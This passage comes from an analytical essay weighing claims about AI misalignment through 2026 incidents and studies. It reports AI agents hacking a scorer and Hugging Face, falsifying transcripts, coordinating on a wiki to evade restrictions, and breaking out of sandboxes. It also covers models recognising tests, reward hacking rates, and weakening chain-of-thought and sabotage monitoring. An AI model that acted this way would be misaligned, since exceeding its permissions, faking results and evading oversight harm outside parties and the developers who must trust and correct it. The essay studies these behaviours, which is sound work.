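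The agents also worked on falsifying the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain altered entries. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, all the alterations were small trials. The agents' stated purpose was nearly always to deceive the automated scorer. Their reasoning about how to hide from people was rare and weak, though the investigators could not rule out that they had missed stronger examples.

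### Did agents sacrifice themselves?

Selsam claims that agents sacrificed themselves for the benefit of the collective during the attacks. The agents used this language themselves, telling one agent in a message to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW" and asking a volunteer in another to accept "permadeath". A volunteer stood to lose its own test result and whatever remained of its budget, but its run would have ended anyway once it submitted an answer.

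Wijk and colleagues call this behavior "self-risking experiments". An agent might deliberately crash the software it was supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would load. Or it might leave behind a script that reported on the scorer after the agent had shut down. Only other agents could benefit from the report, and one agent that left such a script described doing so as altruistic in its chain of thought. The agent that founded the board likewise passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a far larger budget.

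Other details make the behavior look less heroic. Several volunteers had already seen their flag illegitimately and believed the scorer would fail them for it. Recruiters sought out agents whose budgets were nearly gone and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent agreed to an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have given in when a recruiter argued that its score was already lost while the result would "save hundreds". Another, with a very large budget left, objected that stopping would forfeit its chance, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own script shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

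A small calculation shows how much concern for others such decisions imply. Suppose an agent puts its own chance of passing at p, expects an experiment to help B other agents pass, and gives each of their successes a weight w compared with its own. It should volunteer if

w × B > p

For illustration, if an agent had a 5 percent chance of passing and could help a hundred others, a weight of one two-thousandth would be enough for it to volunteer. So the volunteers need not have been devoted to the swarm. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have a weight of zero, and would not volunteer however many peers it could help, unless it was simply obeying the request. The record therefore supports Selsam's more careful statement, that the agents "did not only care about their own nominal reward", better than it supports the picture of self-sacrifice.

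Helping the group was also not the agents' main reason for joining the attack. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's code, or information about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
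| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are accurate, the agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and a minority were also trying to help others pass.

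Training may explain the helpfulness. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and its review found that in rare cases agents had begun to cooperate through improvised channels even where the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced the habit. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This is close to what Selsam means by tendencies that merely correlated with reward, because cooperation was rewarded in one setting and then appeared in another where it brought no reward.

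### The other cases of 2026

The German wiki incident began in the same weeks as the first notes on OpenAI's server. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters investigation, two researchers found in late August that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents used its pages to share ways to complete tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI.

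OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company had known for weeks, and explained in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already made public. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes.

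The wiki case bears on Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect whatever they need for their goals. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, agents created backups and told each other where to look, protecting their means of communication on a site that was not theirs. The case also makes it harder to blame everything on one badly configured server, since agents improvised a message board on a public website as well.

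Hiscott and colleagues note that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety worker writes that Anthropic and Meta noticed their hacking incidents only after OpenAI's became public, and that neither has disclosed nearly as much detail as OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across major developers, including cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has recorded 19 unsanctioned actions.

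These counts show that the problem extends beyond one company. Calculating how often agents misbehave would also require the number of runs in which an agent could have misbehaved but did not.

### Unintended goals or poor containment?

Selsam and Zvi Mowshowitz take such incidents as evidence that models acquire goals their developers did not intend. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and other security critics instead emphasize that a model pursued its assigned score in an environment that failed to contain it. Part of the disagreement is over the word "rogue", which Selsam uses freely. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days and objects that these "do not make a rogue AI". He wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

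A good deal of evidence supports the containment critics. OpenAI trained a model for persistence, gave it impossible tasks and a huge budget, left its monitors off, and missed several warnings. OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers use. A goal that mostly disappears under different instructions is not very robust. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and although seven agents might never have formed a swarm, it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials.

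Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* gives a version of the skeptical reading that compares instructions to a contract. Developers ask for a result, and the program finds a route to it that they failed to foresee or forbid. It also recommends describing what the programs did without saying what they wanted. That advice is sound, but the contract comparison doesn't quite fit the July attack, because the agents weren't exploiting a loophole in the wording. The instructions required each agent to use one specific flaw and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. The agents wrote about this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

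The two readings are partly compatible. Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they kept trying until they got there. If they were pursuing a passing score, that was itself a goal OpenAI did not intend, since it ran the test to measure their actual ability. OpenAI found agents learning such behavior in training. One agent, which had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. Agents probed their surroundings in such ways more often as a training run progressed.

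If the goal is only a passing score, though, it is modest, and the agents could have met it with no further effort. They kept going because they were not sure the flag they already had would count, much like Bostrom's agent rechecking its 32 paperclips. Cheap computing time and a mistaken belief about the scorer were enough to lead the July agents into another company's servers, even though their goal was bounded.

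The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they acted without authorization, in ways they identified as out of bounds in their own reasoning. The recorded incidents don't show that any agent had a lasting agenda against its developers.

### How much the incidents can prove

These cases happened outside any experiment staged to study misbehavior. Nobody was trying to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the attack did real harm. For Selsam, who expects models to see through staged tests, this makes the cases better evidence than a laboratory result. But ExploitGym was also a test, and the agents reasoned constantly about how it would score them, so the attack does not show how they would behave if they thought nothing was being measured.

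As evidence of how often models behave like this, the episode is closer to one observation than to seven hundred, because nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, reading the same messages and urging each other on. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code but went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO".

The runs were also not designed as an experiment on misbehavior with a control group. They mixed solvable tasks with apparently impossible ones, and OpenAI found that an agent could become more likely to join the message board as its task got harder and as it spent more computation on reasoning. But measuring the effect of the training in collaboration would require a comparable model trained without it. OpenAI's later comparison of instructions partly isolates one other factor. Selection distorts the wider list of incidents in both directions. People notice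 cases that do damage and overlook uneventful runs, but Anthropic and Meta found their incidents only once they had a reason to look, and other companies may not have looked.

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could study, and it left out whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. Selsam's premise depends on the answers to these questions. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they worried that it might exaggerate how well coordinated those agents were. If the model had lied, they wrote, "We are not confident we would have detected it." Mother Jones' *We're now relying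 on AI to police AI* (2026) also quotes this passage.

In the argument that unintended goals could lead to runaway industrialization, the incidents best support the claim that a model's goals can extend beyond its task. Agents passed on notes as their runs were ending and set up scripts whose results they would never see. These goals extended only to other agents taking the same test over the next few days. Of 100 agents, 66 also showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials for general use, a slight sign of the instrumental goals that Omohundro described.

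None of the incidents involved physical industry. The agents gathered passwords, private files and access to other people's computers, all of which can be copied or seized within minutes. Building a factory takes land, machines and months of visible work. Nothing in the July record indicates whether the same agents would have tried to build one, or whether they would have got far.

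## Experiments on how models behave when they think no one is watching

The July agents knew they were taking a test, so their conduct does not show whether researchers can still find out how a model behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam calls this the crucial and overlooked problem. The answer depends on how often models recognize tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

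### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The easiest way to measure it is to have a second model read the first one's chain of thought and flag any passage that mentions a possible test, but this misses any awareness the first model doesn't write down.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also looked inside the models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, in which one version told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair they recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and averaged the differences:

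v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. The further a new prompt's activations lie along v, the more the model is processing the prompt like ordinary use and the less like a test.

The experiment used six models with publicly downloadable weights. At the best layer of each model, the score ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random real conversation over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is modest, and the score may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions and real chats differ in style as well as purpose.

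The same models almost never mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers, and the internal score barely predicted which answers would show it. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations toward the "evaluator" side while three of the models were writing, those models mentioned testing more often. A model can therefore carry an internal signal that it is being tested, one that can affect its output, without mentioning the test. Published rates of voiced awareness probably understate how often models are aware of being tested.

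In the one model family whose training stages they could compare, the signal was already present after pretraining, before developers had taught the model to behave as an assistant, and further training strengthened it. So evaluation awareness can arise without any special effort to produce it, and it would be hard to remove by leaving out a particular part of the training.

### How often the newest models notice

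The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed models' growing ability to distinguish tests from real use among the main developments of the previous year. Researchers had already found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize tests of its alignment and often work out their exact purpose, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025).

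The best recent numbers come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, restored each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue it with simulated tools. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The rate in the original, real work was 0.76 percent.

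Models seem to spot tests more easily when the tests are designed to tempt them into misbehaving. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, put Astra through six such environments. Astra voiced awareness that it was being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, did so in 27.7 percent at the high setting.

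In one of Apollo's tasks, a simulated research project, GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

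Anthropic's latest models show the same tendency. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

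### Whether noticing changes what they do

Some evidence suggests that models often notice they are being tested without changing their behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behavior, and by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

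In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against covert behavior, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding relevant information. In tests unlike the training tasks, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But when the researchers altered the model's chain of thought, they found that it acted covertly less often when its reasoning included awareness of an alignment test, and more often when it did not. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model getting better at spotting tests.

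These findings don't necessarily conflict. Most tests give a model no incentive to change its behavior, so an average over many tests can hide a large effect in the few that do, which are the kind Selsam's argument is about.

Researchers can check more directly by altering the model's internals instead of its written reasoning. In an experiment that *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes, Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations to make it behave in tests as it did with real users. The method worked in this case, where the researchers already knew the right answer.

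When Anthropic used a similar method to inhibit Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, the model behaved slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same treatment increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. So awareness of being tested seems to make these models look somewhat better than they are. But part of the change could also come from the method damaging the models, since a slightly damaged model may follow its rules less well. Heidari and colleagues found that changing activations too strongly made some models produce empty or degenerate text.

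In OpenAI's coding comparison, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in the 54,218 tasks, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. As a cruder check, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, although unwritten suspicion still might.

### Cheating learned in training

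Selsam's first premise also includes the claim that unintended goals arise from training. Observing a finished model can't establish this, because it doesn't show where the model's tendencies came from. Anthropic tested the claim directly in late 2025. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training program that they knew a model could cheat on.

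The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with fictional bad actors, and in 12 percent of runs tried to sabotage code when asked to help with research on detecting cheating, though no task had rewarded this behavior. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* attributes the same general conclusion, that learned cheating can grow into more serious misalignment, to Anthropic research published in August.

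This is good evidence that developers do not get exactly what they train for. The result of the safety training is close to what Selsam fears, because the model looked aligned in the kind of situation that training had covered. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often this happens by accident, since the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that rewarded it. They also found that a simple change removed most of the wider misalignment. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but it mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways. What the model learned depended on whether the cheating was presented as acceptable, which developers can partly control.

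Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that a model may start out with generally aligned thoughts, but that enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend those thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

### What the cheating rates say about models in general

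Reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want, resembles the behavior that worries Selsam but is milder. Several organizations now measure it in models from different companies. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often models cheated across 25 scenarios. CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures a similar tendency with different tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports some of CheatBench's results.

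| Model | Gray Swan tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | – | 39% |
| DeepSeek | – | 75% |
| Grok (xAI) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Gemini (Google) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

The highest rate on Gray Swan's list is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences mean less because, with 25 scenarios, one in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Muse Spark had the second-lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, at 39 percent, so any OpenAI model tested there cheated at least that often. On Gray Swan's list, however, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker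 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

A spread this wide counts against the strongest reading of Selsam's premise that models "often" do extreme things to achieve unintended goals. If that behavior followed from the basic method of building language models, companies that use much the same method should get similar results. Rates also change fast within one company, so how a developer trains a model clearly matters a great deal. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could only be solved by breaking out of it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

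A weaker reading, that training always leaves some unintended tendency behind, is still plausible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any case in which a model left the permitted scope or did something the rules expressly prohibited. All the frontier models it tested tried to cheat at some point, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat and regards its figures as lower bounds. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks.

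The weaker reading may be enough to support Selsam's warning, since his scenario needs only one powerful model that people can't restrain, and that model could come from the least careful developer. But the model would have to do much more than cheat. CheatBench counts acts such as looking up a hidden answer key as cheating, and a model that takes a shortcut to finish a task sooner may have no goal beyond it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the tendency to cheat.

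### Has good behavior stopped counting as evidence?

Selsam says that models "may already be" at the last level where good behavior counts. One check on this claim is a honeypot that OpenAI built after the July attack. For some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, the company planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked that system in 55.4 percent of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3 percent of the time.

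Selsam would predict a clean result like Astra's whether or not the model was aligned. But the chains of thought don't fit his explanation very well. When Astra reasoned about the test, it mostly considered whether the problem was meant to be impossible. Sol, which did cheat, also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed. Astra may have recognized the honeypot without writing about it, but a simpler explanation is that the effect of penalizing cheating on other training tasks carried over to this one, as OpenAI intended.

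Astra did not behave well in every test. AISI placed it in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases inventing identities to deceive software developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A model that recognized every test and always behaved well in response would not have attacked in any run.

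These failures are hard to interpret because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the flaws it noticed. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, then its bad behavior is weak evidence too. However, a model that behaves badly whenever it thinks a situation is fake will eventually mistake a real situation for a fake one. AISI points out that models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real attacks.

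The odds calculation looks different when a model passes many tests instead of one. Suppose a misaligned model recognizes a fraction r of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the rest it misbehaves with probability m. Its chance of passing one test is then

P(pass | misaligned) = 1 − m(1 − r)

An aligned model always passes, so n clean results in a row multiply the odds that a model is aligned by 1 ÷ (1 − m(1 − r))^n, provided the tests are independent. With m set at 80 percent for illustration, the multipliers are:

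| Share of tests recognized (r) | 1 clean test | 10 clean tests | 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 165 | more than 10^22 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If models recognize tests at Apollo's rate of about one half, a long run of clean results would still be very strong evidence. Even at 95 percent, a hundred passes would be considerable evidence, though a single pass would be almost no evidence. Selsam's "ocean of future evidence" loses its value only as recognition becomes nearly perfect, and the measured rates of voiced awareness are well below that.

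The real position could be worse than the table shows, for two reasons. First, the tests may not be independent, since a model that recognizes one honeypot will probably recognize others built the same way. Second, a misaligned model could pass tests without recognizing them, by misbehaving only when it is sure that nobody can interfere. Such a model belongs in the bottom row however realistic the tests are, because no responsible experiment can give it real power over its developers.

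Selsam worries most about that last case, and it is hard to see how any behavioral test could settle it. But this was true of weaker models too, so it can't be what makes the present level of capability special. The difference is that models now recognize more of the ordinary tests. On the evidence so far, his "may already be" is defensible for staged temptations, where Apollo itself declined to draw conclusions, but premature for behavior in general. Tests built from real work still find differences between models. When a second model was asked to pick out the real record, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

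In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after real incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Reading a model's internals

Methods that look inside a model could in principle get around this problem by showing what the model is tracking even when it behaves perfectly. Anthropic has already used them to interpret misconduct by Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It found internal signs that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive, which rules out the explanation that it didn't know any better.

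Signs like these do not reveal a model's goals, though. Researchers could know that some activity inside a network corresponds to "test" or "theft" and still not know what the model would do with a power station. A disposition that matters only once people have lost control may leave little trace until then. Internal signals can also mislead. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the score used to separate tests from real conversations worked well at some layers and worse than chance at others. Still, progress in reading these signals would weaken Selsam's claim more than any number of passed honeypot tests, because a model that has learned to look aligned to graders has not necessarily learned to look aligned to someone examining its activations. Developers would have to avoid training models against these measurements, or the models would learn to optimize them too.

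### Reading its chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the same restraint. OpenAI rewards its models for the results of their reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself. Pachocki explains that a model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning. Investigators reconstructed much of the July attack from what the agents had written to themselves.

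Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained less of the evidence a monitor needs than Sol's did, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra can also do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning, and has far more control over what it writes. In one set of tests, models had to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about their private reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. The danger is that a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also do so for its own purposes. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that require a lot of reasoning should still leave evidence.

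A public dispute about Astra's design began just before its release. A normal language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers once before producing the next piece. Astra reuses some layers several times, a technique called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, so more of its computation can happen between written words. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the first report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Six days after the release, US senator Richard Blumenthal sent Altman a letter asking what OpenAI had done to assess the effects on oversight.

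In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki replied that the longest chain of computation in Astra between one written token and the next is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the loops have not yet made much difference. The essay adds that a 32-layer network looped twice is no harder to monitor in principle than a 64-layer network used once. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka similarly notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that making a model larger could have the same effect as reusing layers.

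The critics have a better case about what comes next. A developer can raise the number of loops far more easily than it can build a deeper network, and competitors may go further than OpenAI did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged Pachocki to lead work on a common standard. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that such a standard could use and recommends that companies disclose it. The measure estimates how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing anything down. There is some basis for agreement, since in July 2025 about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, jointly called for preserving this kind of monitoring (TNW, 2026).

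The trend matters more to Selsam's argument than the loops do. OpenAI is fairly sure that the loops did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and Pachocki expects monitoring of reasoning to keep weakening for other reasons: models mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, get better at manipulating their reasoning, and need it less. He hopes to supplement this monitoring with monitors that read a model's internals. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it has not specified the limit.

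A monitor can also watch what a model does. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage, a sensitive monitor that saw all of its reasoning and actions missed very little, but the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses did not always treat the sabotage as urgent. Runaway industrialization would involve many visible actions, but slanted advice on alignment research would involve almost none. Selsam fears models may be close to giving such advice systematically, and OpenAI acknowledges that actions alone can't reliably distinguish deliberately poor safety research from an honest failure. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra, but it tested the model in a simulation that Astra may have recognized.

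## How far AI speeds up its own development, and what slowing it would buy

None of the models in those experiments could overpower humanity. Selsam's warning is about later models, which he thinks AI-assisted research may help produce within a few years. In the second half of 2026, several groups tried to measure how much AI helps with AI research, and their results seem to conflict. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work.

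### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose staff had helped investigate the July attack, made the most thorough attempt to measure the speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

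The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

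METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which Selsam had helped develop.

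Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave this very little weight because the answers came from informal Slack polls and because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and its framing, among other problems.

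Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

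In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is some reason to trust its judgment anyway. He adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had continued at the same rate, apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear once the unreleased models are included.

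METR also examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR wrote that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current ones do.

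### Why the other measurements look different

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than the index, though the lab's work may also have changed in the weeks between.

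OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) covers the company's account of its progress in September. This ratio measures how much work agents do, which could include much that people would not have bothered to do themselves.

The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. Every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

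In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested one research skill by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but had already seen the method.

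Jaffe and Sherburn ran a narrower test in *TasteVal* (October 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. *TasteVal* compared Opus 5.5 on each task with the best attempt among 24 recruited experts, and found that it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

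| Measurement | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind on itself | Growth in an internal capability index, against its trend | No significant speed-up |
| OpenAI on itself | Work by agents, against work by people | 3.1 workdays to 1 |
| Kwa on Anthropic | A researcher's output with coding agents, against output without them | More than 2 times |
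| Epoch AI's October test | Gain from a model's new training method, against the human method | 15% and 2% |
| TasteVal | Efficiency of a model's experiments, against the best human attempt | 2.3 times |

Most of the apparent conflict between the rows arises because they measure different things. A company can have agents do three times as much work as its people without improving its models three times as fast, and a model can be good at choosing experiments but poor at inventing methods. Only the results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure nearly the same thing. They may differ because the companies get different results from using AI, or because their indexes contain different tests. It is hard to tell which, because so much of the Anthropic evidence is redacted.

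### The bottlenecks Selsam named

Coding is the one part of the work that Selsam thinks AI has greatly sped up. The bottlenecks he named are designing and interpreting experiments, deciding what to scale up, and waiting for large runs to finish. A simple formula shows how much faster coding could achieve by itself. If coding takes up a fraction f of the time a project needs, and AI makes coding s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

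1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

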